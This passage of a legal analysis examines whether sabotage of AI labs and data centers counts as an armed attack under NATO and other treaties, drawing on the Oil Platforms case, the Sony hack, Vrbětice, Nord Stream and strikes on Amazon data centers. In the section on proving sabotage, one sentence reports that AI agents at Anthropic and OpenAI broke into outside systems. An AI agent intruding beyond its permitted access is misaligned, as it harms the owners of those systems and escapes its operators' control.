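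The argument would also turn theft into an armed attack. A rival that steals a lab's weights can wipe out its lead as effectively as one that ruins its training run, so if the lost lead is what matters, a great deal of ordinary spying would become a reason for war. China could complain of a similar loss from the American export controls on advanced chips, introduced in 2022, which were meant to hold back its AI development. Export controls differ from sabotage because a state may normally decide what its companies sell abroad but has no such right to break into a foreign company's computers, and the *Tallinn Manual* experts included an operation's presumed legitimacy among their factors. That difference does not exclude theft, which also involves breaking in.

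Even if allies accepted the argument, it is unclear what force could achieve. Bombing the rival's data centers would not bring back the ruined model. It could set the rival back and so restore the balance between the two countries, but that would be an attempt to stop the rival from becoming dangerous later. France and Brazil reject such preventive self-defense, and Germany says force is unlawful against a prospective attacker who has not begun an attack.

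An ally such as Estonia, which has signaled that it will revise its position, could state that destroying a model on which national defense depends may be an armed attack even if no machine is damaged. This would not protect ordinary commercial training runs, but it would give the other allies a specific claim to accept or reject before a crisis.

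## Whether an attack on a private company is an attack on its country

Defense treaties protect countries, but most frontier labs belong to companies. A lab's location, its owners' nationality, and its work for the public or the armed forces can each link it to a state. These links may be to different countries. Google DeepMind, for example, is based in London, has an American owner, and could supply its models to any friendly government.

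### What the treaties protect

The treaties' mutual defense clauses focus on where an attack happens and don't mention who owns the building that was hit. Under Article 6 of the North Atlantic Treaty, an armed attack on an ally includes one "on the territory of any of the Parties" within the treaty area. The EU's clause applies to armed aggression against a member "on its territory", and ANZUS covers its members' home territory.

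The drafters considered ownership when they wrote about vessels and aircraft. NATO's clause covers the "forces, vessels, or aircraft" of its members, while ANZUS covers only "public" vessels, which leaves out merchant ships. No clause mentions a member's companies or its citizens' property abroad.

The US–Japan treaty leaves slightly more room for doubt because it requires an attack to be both "against either Party" and in Japan. A rival might argue that a drone attack on an American company near Tokyo was not an attack on either government. That argument is weak under general international law, because the UN General Assembly's 1974 definition of aggression includes the use of any weapons "against the territory of another State", whoever owns the target.

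An attack on private property can count as an attack on the country because a government is supposed to control the use of force in its own territory. A foreign drone strike on Paris violates that control whether it hits a ministry or a bakery. If private ownership removed protection, a rival could bomb most of the homes and factories in a market economy without its being considered an attack on the country. On September 11, 2001, hijackers flew private companies' airliners into office towers that a private developer had leased that summer, killing people from dozens of countries. The allies treated this as an attack on the United States. Nobody suggested excluding the towers, though the allies might have responded the same way to the strike on the Pentagon alone.

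The nationality of a lab's owners matters mainly for other kinds of response, such as demanding compensation for a company's losses abroad or imposing sanctions over them. In 1898, during the Spanish-American War, the US Navy cut telegraph cables that belonged to a British company. *The Legal and Policy Fallout from Data Center Strikes* (Abuwasel, 2026) recounts how Britain sought compensation and lost before a tribunal in 1923. Although the company was British, the tribunal regarded cutting the cables as a legitimate act of war because the company's contracts obliged it to carry Spanish official messages.

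### The tankers and the oil platforms

The International Court of Justice considered attacks on private property in a case that arose from the Iran–Iraq war of the 1980s. Both sides were attacking merchant ships in the Persian Gulf, and the US Navy was escorting Kuwaiti tankers that had switched to the American flag. On October 16, 1987, a missile hit one of these tankers, the *Sea Isle City*, near Kuwait and injured six of its crew. The United States blamed Iran and attacked Iranian oil platforms three days later. In April 1988, after a mine damaged an American warship and injured ten sailors, American forces attacked two more groups of platforms. Iran sued, and the United States argued that it had acted in self-defense.

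According to *Case concerning Oil Platforms* (2003), the International Court of Justice's summary of its judgment, the United States had to show that Iran had carried out an armed attack on the United States itself. One incident it cited was the mining of the *Texaco Caribbean*, an American-owned tanker under a foreign flag. The court held that an attack on this ship was "not in itself to be equated with an attack on that State", meaning the United States. The United States also complained that its citizens had suffered severe financial losses, but its case still failed.

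A ship's flag connects it to a state in roughly the way a building's location does. International waters belong to no state, so lawyers go by where a ship is registered rather than who its shareholders are. By the same logic, a fire set at Google DeepMind's London lab would, if it was grave enough, be an attack on Britain rather than the United States, even though DeepMind's owner, Alphabet, is American. The United States would then owe help as Britain's ally.

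The judges did not decide whether a missile strike on one merchant ship flying a country's flag is an armed attack on that country, because they found insufficient evidence that Iran had fired at the *Sea Isle City*. They added that all the incidents together, even if Iran was responsible, did not seem to amount to an armed attack on the United States. They accepted, however, that mining a single military vessel might be enough. A government may therefore find it easier to claim self-defense when a rival hits its armed forces than when a rival does similar damage to a company.

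The International Court of Justice also considered whom Iran had meant to hit. If Iran fired the missile from more than 100 kilometers away, as the United States alleged, it could not have aimed at that particular tanker. There was also no proof that anyone had laid the mines specifically to harm American ships. On land, a saboteur would find it hard to argue from this that an attack on a company is an attack on a state only if the attacker wanted to hurt the state. Anyone who sends drones to a data center outside Paris intends to use force in France, even if Mistral is the only intended victim. The argument is stronger for malware that accidentally spreads from its intended target to a lab in another country.

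The judges treated the destruction of the oil platforms as a use of armed force that self-defense did not justify, even though Iran's national oil company ran the platforms as a business. But the company belonged to the Iranian state, so the ruling does not settle whether the judges would have treated privately owned platforms the same way.

### The Sony Pictures hack

In November 2014, hackers calling themselves the Guardians of Peace broke into Sony Pictures Entertainment, a film studio in California that was about to release *The Interview*, a comedy about the assassination of North Korea's leader, Kim Jong-un. According to the FBI's statement in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Update in Sony Investigation*, the hackers stole emails and personal records, disabled thousands of computers, and forced the studio to take its whole network offline. Segal's *The Top Five Cyber Policy Developments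 of 2014* reports that the attack damaged about two thirds of the studio's computers and servers. The group also threatened attacks like those of September 11 if the film was shown. Major theater chains refused to show the film, and Sony halted its release, but the studio reversed that decision after President Obama criticized it.

On December 19, the FBI blamed the North Korean government, citing shared internet infrastructure and similarities to earlier North Korean malware. It withheld some of its evidence. Several outside experts suspected a disgruntled employee instead.

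Obama said he did not consider the Sony hack an act of war but "an act of cybervandalism that was very costly", as quoted in McDuffee's *Obama Says the North Korea Hack Was ‘Cybervandalism,’ Not Cyber War* (2014). Senator John McCain disagreed and called it a new form of warfare. On January 2, 2015, Obama imposed sanctions on three North Korean organizations and ten officials. American officials said none of them was directly implicated in the hack, according to Reuters' *U.S. slaps more sanctions on North Korea after Sony hack* (2015). North Korea had also temporarily lost its internet connection in December, and the State Department declined to comment on the cause. American prosecutors later charged a North Korean programmer, Park Jin Hyok, over the Sony hack and other attacks, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *North Korean Regime-Backed Programmer Charged With Conspiracy*.

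Michael Schmitt wrote in Just Security's *International Law and Cyber Attacks* that it "makes no difference that Sony is a private company", because the hacked computers were in the United States. He thought North Korea had violated American sovereignty if it was responsible, but that the hack fell short of an armed attack because destroying data and disrupting business was not grave enough. The University of Virginia School of Law's *The Sony Hack* found this reasoning persuasive but left room for a different answer if the hackers had destroyed physical systems.

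*The 2014 Sony Hack and the Role of International Law* (2017) takes a harder line, saying that the operation was more than a hack and, as a whole, was arguably an orchestrated attack on the United States. That fairly describes the hackers' method, but they did not carry out their threats against theaters. Since the American government believes that any illegal use of force can justify self-defense, Obama's choice of words suggests that he did not want to call the hack a use of force. However, "act of war" is a political phrase, and he may have been choosing a response more than stating a legal view.

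After the hack, the FBI accused North Korea of trying to harm an American business and suppress Americans' freedom of expression, and it listed cyber threats among the gravest dangers to national security. The US government treated a company's loss as a national concern but responded with sanctions.

Japan's reaction to the Sony Pictures hack shows how one foreign owner's government responded, because Sony Pictures belonged to Sony Corporation in Tokyo. A reporter asked the Japanese government's spokesman, Yoshihide Suga, whether this was an attack on a Japanese company, and he declined to comment while the Americans were investigating, according to the Prime Minister's Office of Japan's *Press Conference by the Chief Cabinet Secretary* (2014). Four days later he condemned the hack and supported the American measures, but had no plans for formal consultations with Washington, according to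 the same office. The Star's *Japan, wary of North Korea, works to secure infrastructure after Sony attack* (2014) reported that people in Japan saw the hack largely as an American problem. Japan left the lead to the United States, where the computers were, but this does not prove that ownership is irrelevant, because Tokyo had little reason to claim an armed attack over damage of this kind.

### The strikes on Amazon's data centers

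The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026, and Iran fired missiles and drones at targets in neighboring states. Early on March 1, Iranian Shahed drones hit two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Amazon said a nearby drone strike damaged a third site, in Bahrain, according to The Record's *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services*. It is unclear whether Iran had aimed at that site and missed.

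The strikes damaged the buildings and cut their power, and the water used to fight the fires did more damage. Amazon divides each of its cloud regions into zones, groups of data centers with separate power and cooling, so that customers can keep working if one zone fails. The drones disabled two of the three zones in the UAE at once, so the usual backup arrangements did not work. About 60 Amazon services failed or slowed down. Abuwasel lists three large banks, two payment companies and the ride-hailing platform Careem among the businesses that reported outages.

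In September, Amazon announced that it could not recover data held only in one of the UAE zones, and its Bahrain region was still effectively offline (Haranas, 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). Most customers had restored their operations elsewhere from backups or from data they could still reach.

Iranian state television said the Revolutionary Guards, a branch of Iran's armed forces, had struck "to identify the role of these centres" in supporting enemy military and intelligence work. Other state media justified the strikes by saying the American military used AI systems hosted by Amazon, such as Claude, to analyze intelligence and simulate war. There was no public evidence that these buildings did such work. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, from the British defense institute RUSI, says it is highly unlikely that Iran knew whether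 they did. It suggests that Iran also wanted to disrupt daily life and damage the Gulf states' reputation as safe places to invest.

The host states treated Iran's attacks as attacks on themselves. Bahrain led the effort at the United Nations on behalf of the Gulf states and Jordan, and on March 11 the Security Council voted 13–0 for *Resolution 2817* (2026). The resolution condemns Iran's attacks "against the territories" of seven countries, including Bahrain and the UAE, and calls them "armed attacks". It affirms the right of individual and collective self-defense and deplores the targeting of critical civilian infrastructure, but it does not mention Amazon or data centers. The UAE then reaffirmed its right to defend its "territory, people, and vital facilities" (quoted in Aletihad, 2026).

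This supports the view that a foreign-owned building still has the protection of the country where it stands. It is weaker evidence about a strike on a data center alone, because Iran had also hit airports, energy facilities and residential areas, and the Council judged the attacks together.

The Gulf states had a recognized right to fight back, but according to Stein (2026), they had not joined the fighting three weeks into the war. The United States was already bombing Iran before the first drone reached Amazon, so it did not need the loss of an American company's buildings as a reason to use force. Its agreement with Bahrain required only an urgent meeting.

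American strikes resumed in July, and Iran claimed to have destroyed Amazon's main site in Bahrain with cruise missiles. TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) found no independent confirmation. Iran had earlier threatened Stargate UAE, a huge AI data center planned for Abu Dhabi and backed by OpenAI, Nvidia, the Emirati company G42 and Japan's SoftBank.

### When a data center is a lawful target

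Much of the legal argument over the Amazon strikes concerned whether a data center is a lawful target. The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, governs that question, while the rules on self-defense determine whether a strike is an armed attack. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* covers only the law of armed conflict and points out that this law binds both sides equally, whoever started the war.

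Whether a strike is an armed attack and whether its target is lawful are separate questions. An unprovoked missile strike on an army barracks is a classic armed attack, even though a barracks is a lawful target in war. A state already fighting lawfully in self-defense can still commit a war crime by bombing a purely civilian lab. If a rival sent drones against a French data center in peacetime, it could not excuse the attack by proving that the French army used the servers. The strike would itself begin an armed conflict, and the army's use of the servers would then matter for whether the rival had also broken the rules on targeting.

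Under those rules, a building is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage at the time. A contract between its owner and an army is not enough, because the building itself must serve the military or be due to do so. If there is doubt, the prevailing view is that attackers must presume the building is civilian. Just Security adds that an attacker must establish that a building is a military objective before striking it, so Iran could not lawfully strike the data centers to find out what they were for.

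Whether an AI data center is a lawful target depends largely on what its chips are being used for. It can be a target if it runs or updates a model for military operations, but not merely because it trained a model that the armed forces later began using. A lab in the middle of an ordinary commercial training run therefore has a stronger claim to protection, but an outsider can rarely tell what a run is for. RUSI notes that cloud companies do not publish where they host each client's work and can move it between buildings.

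If a data center serves both civilian and military customers, the whole building may become a lawful target. The attacker must still ensure that the expected civilian harm is not excessive. The United States and Israel do not count the building's civilian parts separately when weighing this harm, but the International Committee of the Red Cross does. A lab that accepts military work therefore exposes its other customers in the same building to some risk.

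### Military work and critical infrastructure status

A peacetime attack on a lab may look graver if the lab does military work, since the damage could weaken a country's defenses as well as the company's business, but that work does not usually change which country was attacked. If the American armed forces used a model made by Mistral, an attack on Mistral's French data center would still be an attack on France. Article 6 covers an ally's "forces", and on any ordinary reading these do not include a supplier's servers. If the servers belonged to the American military and stood on an American base in France, both countries could plausibly claim to be victims.

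A limited military presence does not turn a business into a military site. In *Oil Platforms*, the United States argued that Iran had used its platforms for military purposes. The judges were not convinced that the limited military presence and communications on the platforms justified treating them as military installations. A lab with a small defense contract could use similar reasoning to the judges' if a rival state called it part of the enemy's military.

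In September 2024, Britain classed data centers as critical national infrastructure, alongside power and water supplies. RUSI notes that rules in the European Union and the United States also treat data centers as critical or essential. This status comes from domestic law, so it cannot add anything to a treaty that other countries have signed. It does help as evidence, because a government that had classed data centers as vital before an attack could not easily be accused of exaggerating their importance afterward. Some governments also mention critical infrastructure when they describe cyberattacks that could be armed attacks.

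The British status applies to data centers, so it would strengthen Britain's case over the drone strike and the destroyed chips. It would help less with the corrupted run, because the data center would keep working and only the model would be useless. It might not cover a fire at researchers' offices at all.

The Sony hack suggests that designating a company as critical infrastructure may have little effect on whether an attack on it counts as an attack on its country. CISA's *Commercial Facilities Sector* places film studios in a critical infrastructure sector with casinos, zoos and shopping malls, but Obama did not treat the hack as an armed attack. The lawyer Paul Rosenzweig, who had worked at the department responsible for the list, did not know that studios were on it. "If everything is critical, then nothing truly is critical," he wrote in *Entertainment IS Critical Infrastructure*.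 An attack on an AI model that hospitals and banks rely on would be a much better test of the designation's effect, but allies would then be responding to the harm to hospitals and banks, and the designation would only confirm how serious that harm was.

### A lab spread across three countries

Suppose a lab in London belongs to an American company and trains its models on chips in a Gulf state that has no defense treaty with Britain or the United States. Which country is the victim then depends on where the rival does the damage. The table assumes each attack is grave enough to be an armed attack.

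| Attack | Country attacked | Who would owe help |
|---|---|---|
| Fire at the London lab | Britain | NATO members, including the United States |
| Drone strike on the chips in the Gulf | The Gulf state | Nobody under these treaties |
| Drone strike on the owner's offices in California | The United States | NATO members, including Britain |

After the Gulf strike, Britain and the United States could still use force without a treaty if the Gulf state declared an armed attack and asked for their help. If it chose to stay out of the fight, neither country could use force on its behalf. In *Oil Platforms*, the United States did not claim to be defending the neutral countries whose ships Iran had allegedly attacked, and the judges noted that such a claim would have required a request from the victim.

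Washington might argue that the attack on its company's property was an attack on the United States. It made part of that argument in *Oil Platforms*, when it listed an American-owned ship alongside American-flagged ones. The court's answer on the *Texaco Caribbean* and the wording of Article 6 both count against the argument. Under Article 6, Britain and the other allies have promised nothing about American property in the Gulf.

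Cyber sabotage makes it harder to determine where an attack took place. If hackers broke into the London office and used its access to overheat the chips, they would violate British sovereignty, but the physical destruction would happen in the Gulf. Britain could complain about the intrusion, but the Gulf state would have the main claim to have suffered an armed attack. If the hackers only corrupted the training run, the company's losses would extend to London and California, but no country would have a strong claim to have suffered an armed attack.

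Britain would have a stronger case if the damage abroad caused serious harm at home. Abuwasel notes that many businesses affected by the Amazon strikes had no real presence in the Middle East and did not know that their computing passed through it. If British hospitals relied on a model running in the Gulf, and patients died when drones destroyed the chips, Britain could point to deaths on its own territory. The rival would reply that it had attacked a building in another country and had neither intended nor foreseen those deaths. Britain could answer this better if it had already said publicly that its hospitals depended on that site.

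The company can avoid much of this uncertainty by choosing where to put its machines. Chips in Britain or France fall within NATO's treaty area whatever the owner's nationality. If the company must train in a country without a treaty, it can at least keep a recent copy of the weights in an allied country, so that it does not end up like the Amazon customers whose only data was in the affected zone.

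## How secrecy and doubt about the culprit block a treaty response

Where an attack does its damage usually settles which country was the victim, but before allies use force, they also need to know who was behind it. In the drone strike this is clear, because the rival state doesn't try to hide its role. In the other three cases the rival hides its role, and if it does so well enough, even sabotage grave enough to be an armed attack may bring no treaty response.

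### What attribution involves

Attribution means establishing who carried out an attack and whether a state is legally responsible for it. That takes answers to three questions.

1. Which machine or person did it? Investigators trace malware to a server, or a fire to the people who lit it, mainly with technical and forensic evidence.
2. Who directed them? The server may belong to an innocent company that the hackers also broke into, and an arsonist may know his employer only as a name in a messaging app. Investigators usually need intercepted messages, payment records or an informant to get further.
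3. Is a state legally responsible? Lawyers can disagree about this even when nobody disputes the facts.

Police can convict an arsonist within months and never learn who paid him.

A state is responsible for the acts of its own soldiers and intelligence officers, even when they exceed their orders. For other people, governments and courts rely on articles that the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001, which treat a private person's act as the state's if he acted on its instructions or under its direction or control. A state is therefore responsible if its intelligence officer pays a petty criminal to burn down a lab's offices, but probably not if the officer only tells sympathizers that AI labs are the enemy and one of them then attacks a lab. A state can also become responsible afterward by adopting the act as its own, as Iran did after militants seized the American embassy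 in Tehran in 1979.

In the Nicaragua case, the International Court of Justice held that the United States would be responsible for the contras' abuses only if it had "effective control" of the operations in which they committed them, even though it had helped choose their targets. In 1999 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia proposed a looser test, overall control of an organized group, but in 2007 the International Court of Justice declined to use it for state responsibility. A rival could therefore support a hacking group for years, let it pick its own targets, and escape legal responsibility when the group ruins a training run. It might still break the law by knowingly letting hackers operate from its territory, but the attack would not legally count as its own.

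### How much proof is enough

No treaty specifies how much proof a state needs before it acts in self-defense, and the International Court of Justice has described the standard differently in different cases. In *Oil Platforms*, the court found the evidence against Iran insufficient, and Judge Rosalyn Higgins complained in a separate opinion that it never said what standard it was applying. The Dutch government wants adequate proof of an attack's origin and convincing proof of who was responsible, but another government could apply the same standard to the same evidence and reach the opposite conclusion. Many governments also deny that they have any duty to publish their evidence.

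NATO leaves each of its 32 members to decide for itself who was behind an attack. Allies can pool intelligence, but a government that wants to avoid a confrontation can always ask for more proof. Sarah Wiedemar, a cyber defense researcher at ETH Zurich, writes in an article for Centrum Balticum that it is still unclear whether anyone could trace a cyberattack to a state with enough certainty to justify a political response, let alone a military one.

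The allies did not insist on courtroom proof in 2001. NATO's secretary general, George Robertson, called the facts "clear and compelling" after a classified American briefing on October 2, and it helped that hardly any allied government doubted the conclusion. A similar briefing would have to be much more persuasive if China denied interfering with a French company's training run and offered to send its own experts to help find the bug.

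### Declaring an attack, asking for help and acting in time

Even with good proof, allies cannot act until the victim declares that it has suffered an armed attack and asks for help. In the Nicaragua case, El Salvador did both, but only in August 1984, years after the United States had begun to support the contras. Honduras and Costa Rica did neither. The judges counted this against the United States. They also noted that the United States had never reported to the Security Council that it was acting in self-defense, which suggested that it had not believed it was.

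Force must also be necessary. The United States did not act against Nicaragua until several months after El Salvador's army had beaten back the rebels' main offensive in January 1981, so the judges did not accept that El Salvador still needed defending. In *Oil Platforms* they doubted necessity because the United States had repeatedly complained to Iran about mines and attacks on shipping, but there was no evidence that it had complained about military activity on the platforms it then destroyed.

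Some delay before using force is acceptable. The United States began bombing Afghanistan 26 days after September 11, and few governments objected, since al-Qaeda was still there and dangerous. But as months pass, a victim must rely more on the prospect of another attack to justify force, because armed reprisals for past attacks are unlawful. A longer investigation into covert sabotage therefore improves the evidence against the culprit but weakens the argument that force is still necessary.

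### The explosions at Vrbětice

The closest real parallel to the fire at the AI company happened in Vrbětice, a hamlet in eastern Czechia. An ammunition depot there exploded on October 16, 2014, killing two employees of Imex Group, a private Czech company. A second depot exploded on December 3. Imex leased both from a state-owned institute, according to *Russian attacks in the Czech Republic* (2021), by the Polish research center OSW. Residents had to leave their homes, and recovering the bodies took a month, according to Global Voices' *Czech-Russian relations hit new low after Prague accuses Moscow of state-sponsored terrorism* (2021). Czech police estimated the damage at more than a billion crowns, or over $40 million.

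The first explosion looked like an accident at first. The Czech government did not publicly name a culprit until April 17, 2021, six and a half years later, when Prime Minister Andrej Babiš said there was a reasonable suspicion that officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, were involved. The police were looking for two men whom Britain had already accused of a poisoning there in 2018.

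The ammunition belonged to EMCO, a Bulgarian arms company. *Crisis in Czech-Russian Relations* (Ogrodnik 2021) reports that Czech intelligence believed some of it was on its way to Ukraine, though EMCO denied this. Babiš at first said that Russia had attacked a Bulgarian trader's goods and not the Czech Republic, but he softened the remark after an outcry. His original claim was legally weak because the explosions happened on Czech soil. Still, a government that wanted to avoid a quarrel over a sabotaged lab could similarly say that the attack was on a company's model and not on the country.

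Czechia expelled 18 Russian embassy staff, and Russia denied involvement and expelled 20 Czech diplomats. On April 22 the Czech foreign minister, Jakub Kulhánek, took the evidence to the North Atlantic Council and asked for further support, according to the Czech Foreign Ministry's *Minister Kulhánek acquainted NATO allies with evidence* (2021). The allies accepted his account, and NATO's *North Atlantic Council statement in solidarity with the Czech Republic* refers to "activities by Russian operatives" that resulted in the explosions and declares "full solidarity". But the allies "stopped short of offering joint action", according to AFP's *NATO 'in full solidarity' with Czechs over Russia standoff* (2021). Czechia did not invoke Article 5, or even the consultation clause in Article 4. Slovakia and the three Baltic states were among the allies that expelled Russian diplomats in sympathy,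 according to Babel's *The investigation in the Czech Republic confirmed the involvement of Russia*.

The European Union was more careful to attribute the finding to the Czech Republic. Its statement, reproduced by Norway's foreign ministry as *EU-erklæring i solidaritet med Den tsjekkiske republikk* (Utenriksdepartementet, 2021), condemned "illegal activities" and took "extremely seriously" the Czech conclusion that GRU officers were responsible. The presidents of the Bucharest Nine, a group of eastern NATO members, went furthest. Their *Wspólna deklaracja dziewięciu prezydentów po szczycie B-9 w Bukareszcie* condemned Russian "acts of sabotage on Alliance territory" as a grave violation of international law but did not call them an armed attack.

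Czech police shelved the case in April 2024, and nobody has stood trial. The interior minister, Vít Rakušan, said the police had proved the GRU's role "clearly and without any doubt", according to bne IntelliNews' *Czech police point to Russia's GRU*. They could not continue the investigation because Russia had refused to help, arguing that doing so could harm its sovereignty and important interests, Brno Daily reported.

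Once police had identified the suspects in the 2014 Vrbětice attack as GRU officers, Russia's legal responsibility was straightforward, because a state is responsible for what its agents do. The seven-year delay was a far bigger obstacle. By 2021 there was no attack left to stop, so Czechia would have had to argue that Russian operations elsewhere in Europe were part of a campaign that still threatened it, which it never did. The delay may not have been the only reason there was no treaty response, since two deaths and $40 million of damage might not have counted as an armed attack even in 2014.

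### The Nord Stream explosions

On September 26, 2022, explosions near the Danish island of Bornholm ruptured three of the four Nord Stream pipelines, which ran under the Baltic Sea from Russia to Germany. Three days later, the North Atlantic Council attributed the damage to "deliberate, reckless, and irresponsible acts of sabotage" but did not name a culprit.

Several Western countries initially blamed Russia for the Nord Stream blasts, while Russia accused American and British intelligence agencies, according to Associated Press' *Former Ukrainian officer goes on trial over Nord Stream gas pipeline blasts* (2026). Investigators later turned to Ukraine. Each suspect had a plausible motive. Ukraine wanted to cut Russia's income, and the United States had long opposed the pipelines. Russia partly owned them, but it stood to benefit from mistrust between Ukraine and its allies and from a way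 out of several lawsuits, according to DW's *Germany* (2026). Sweden and Denmark closed their own investigations in February 2024 without charging anyone.

German investigators got further by finding the boat. Germany's highest criminal court, the BGH, set out the evidence in *StB 60/25* (2025), when it decided to keep a suspect in custody. A crew that kept no logbook had chartered the sailing yacht *Andromeda* through a middleman, who presented forged papers and asked for a boat without the usual tracking system. In January 2023, investigators found traces of RDX and HMX on board, the same military explosives found on metal at the blast sites. A transport operator's testimony, Polish border records and a comparison of passport photographs then led them to Serhii K., who had been an officer in a Ukrainian special forces unit.

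That evidence is good about the boat and fairly good about the man, but the link to a state rests mainly on inference. The judges thought it highly probable that a foreign state had ordered the operation, because the crew had military explosives, real identity documents with false details, great skill and what looked like a political aim. They treated Ukraine's role as an assumption, and they applied the test for detaining a suspect, which is lower than the test for convicting one.

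It was the defense that insisted a state was behind the attack, because K.'s lawyers hoped to win him the immunity that officials normally have abroad for acts of state. The judges replied that this immunity does not cover covert sabotage that infringes another country's sovereignty. Private companies owned the pipelines, but Germany had backed the project politically, and the blasts had made the sections on German territory useless. A lab's host government could use the same reasoning to show that damage to a company wronged the state. But that reasoning would not establish an armed attack, because a breach of sovereignty is much less serious.

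In July 2026, German prosecutors announced charges against K. and alleged that Ukrainian state authorities, without specifying which ones, had ordered him and six others to carry out the attack (Ford, 2026, *Nord Stream blast ordered by Ukraine, say German prosecutors*). A week later, Ukraine's prosecutor general replied that an unfinished Ukrainian investigation had so far found no evidence of official involvement, and proposed a joint team with Germany (Taha, 2026, *Ukraine denies involvement in Nord Stream blasts*).

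K. denies the charges. His trial opened in Hamburg on October 14, 2026, and the court soon refused to drop the case after his lawyers argued, among other things, that permission to testify was missing, according to *Nord-Stream-Verfahren geht weiter* (Kahlcke, 2026). By early December the judges had held almost a third of the planned hearings, which run until June 2027. They have set no date for a verdict, according to *Следствие подвели* (Бойков and Костина, 2026) in the Russian pro-government newspaper Izvestia.

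Not all allies have helped. A Polish court blocked the extradition of another suspect, citing insufficient information, and Prime Minister Donald Tusk, who had said that handing the man over was not in Poland's interest, declared the case closed. A further suspect, whom Croatian police arrested in August, has applied for asylum there. The German lawyer Jens Ferner told DW that without full access to intelligence, the court can't conclusively verify the investigators' account and the defense can't disprove it. A conviction might therefore settle what K. did but leave it disputed who gave the order.

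If the prosecutors are right, allies that had used force against Russia in the autumn of 2022 would have attacked the wrong country. Even if someone had proved Ukraine's role that autumn, it is hard to imagine Germany asking for help under Article 5 against a country it was arming.

### Why sabotage of a lab is harder to prove

The explosions at Vrbětice and under the Baltic were obvious, but a corrupted training run may look like bad luck. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model in 2024 on about 16,000 chips, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or roughly one every three hours, mostly from hardware faults. Engineers could see and fix those failures, whereas a careful saboteur would aim for a run that finishes normally but produces a poor model. To find out why the model was poor, the company would have to compare its data and code with clean copies, test chips for silent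 errors and perhaps repeat part of the run. Each step takes time and expensive computing power, which the company may reasonably prefer to use on the next model.

Even if a lab found signs of tampering, they would not show that a state was responsible. In 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, said it had dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with the training of an AI model. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their own AI agents had broken into outside systems. States also plant false clues. The Russian military hackers who disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea made their malware resemble North Korean code.

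A company may want to hide that an intruder ruined its model, because admitting it could frighten investors and customers and might lead them to distrust its earlier models. OpenAI kept quiet about a hacker who got into its internal messaging system in early 2023. According to The New York Times, its executives did not tell the FBI because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. They may well have been right, but the company decided on its own whether a state was involved. If the managers of a European lab did the same after a corrupted training run, their government would have no attack to declare and no reason to ask its allies for help. A legal duty to report suspected sabotage would address this, but only for sabotage that the company notices.

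An ally's intelligence service might know who was responsible within days, perhaps because it was reading the saboteur's messages. Publishing the proof would show the rival how it was caught and probably end that access. The Washington Post reported in June 2023 that, three months before the Nord Stream explosions, a European ally had warned the CIA of a Ukrainian plan to attack the pipelines. The public learned of the warning only because someone leaked classified documents.

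Suppose American intelligence learns that a rival state corrupted a training run at the French AI lab Mistral. Only France can declare an armed attack and ask for help, so the United States has to decide whether to tell France. If it does, France must persuade the other 30 allies using American evidence that it may not be free to show them. Telling France is more awkward if the United States discovered the sabotage while spying on Mistral itself. The United States could share only a summary of the evidence, but allies might not believe it. After the Sony hack, the FBI withheld part of its evidence, and several outside experts did not believe its conclusion.

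The fire and the destroyed chips are easier to investigate because they leave physical evidence. Police might find the arsonists within weeks from camera footage and phone records, and engineers could recover the malware that disabled the cooling. But the person who ordered either attack may be safely abroad, as the men accused in the Vrbětice case are. The allies could make a conditional declaration, as they did on September 12, 2001, to worry the rival while the investigation continues. Force would still become harder to justify as necessary as time passed, so the host country would also need to look for evidence that the saboteur was preparing to strike again.

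## What allies may do when an attack falls short of an armed attack

If sabotage of a lab was not an armed attack, or the host country never calls it one, the allies may not use force in that country's defense. They can still meet, impose sanctions, expel diplomats, send investigators and lend computing power. The host country can sometimes go further and break a legal obligation to the rival state. These responses differ mainly in whether they would normally be unlawful and whether anyone has to show that a state was behind the attack.

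| Response | Normally unlawful? | Must a state be responsible for the sabotage? | Open to an ally that was not harmed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultation | No | No | Yes |
| Unfriendly but lawful acts | No | No | Yes |
| Countermeasures | Yes | Yes | Disputed |
| Acts under a plea of necessity | Yes | No | Doubtful, unless its own essential interests are in danger |

### A meeting under Article 4

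NATO members had requested consultations under Article 4 nine times by the end of September 2025. Turkey made five of the requests, mostly over the wars in Iraq and Syria, and eight eastern members made one together on the day Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Poland and Estonia asked for meetings in September 2025 after Russian drones and fighter jets entered their airspace. None of the nine requests was mainly about a cyberattack or damage to a company.

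The results of consultations depend on the other governments. Two days after Poland requested consultations in 2025, NATO announced Eastern Sentry, an operation that put more aircraft and air defenses on its eastern border. In 2003, France, Germany and Belgium delayed planning for Turkey's defense for weeks because they feared it would make war in Iraq look inevitable.

After a corrupted training run, France could use an Article 4 meeting to ask whether labs in other allied countries had found similar tampering. A second case would make it less likely that the corruption was accidental. But 31 other governments would learn that a French company's model was useless, and a leak could alert its customers.

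### Sanctions and expulsions

Retorsion is an unfriendly act that breaks no legal obligation. Because the act is lawful, a government does not need to justify it or prove who carried out the sabotage. Under the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations, for example, a government can expel any foreign diplomat at any time without giving a reason.

After the fire, France could expel intelligence officers working at the rival's embassy and ask its allies to do the same. This would disrupt some operations, but a service that recruits arsonists through messaging apps needs fewer officers nearby than it once did.

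Sanctions are harder to classify because only some need to be justified as countermeasures. States may decide who enters their territory, so a travel ban is lawful, and freezing a hacker's bank account usually is too. But freezing the reserves of the rival's central bank might violate the immunity of state property, and a trade ban might break a trade agreement unless a security exception applies. If so, governments would have to justify these sanctions as countermeasures. In CCDCOE's *Scenario 17*, a worked example for legal advisers, the fictional victim makes three separate requests of its allies. It asks them to name the culprit together, to impose travel bans and asset freezes on individual hackers, and to take countermeasures against the responsible state.

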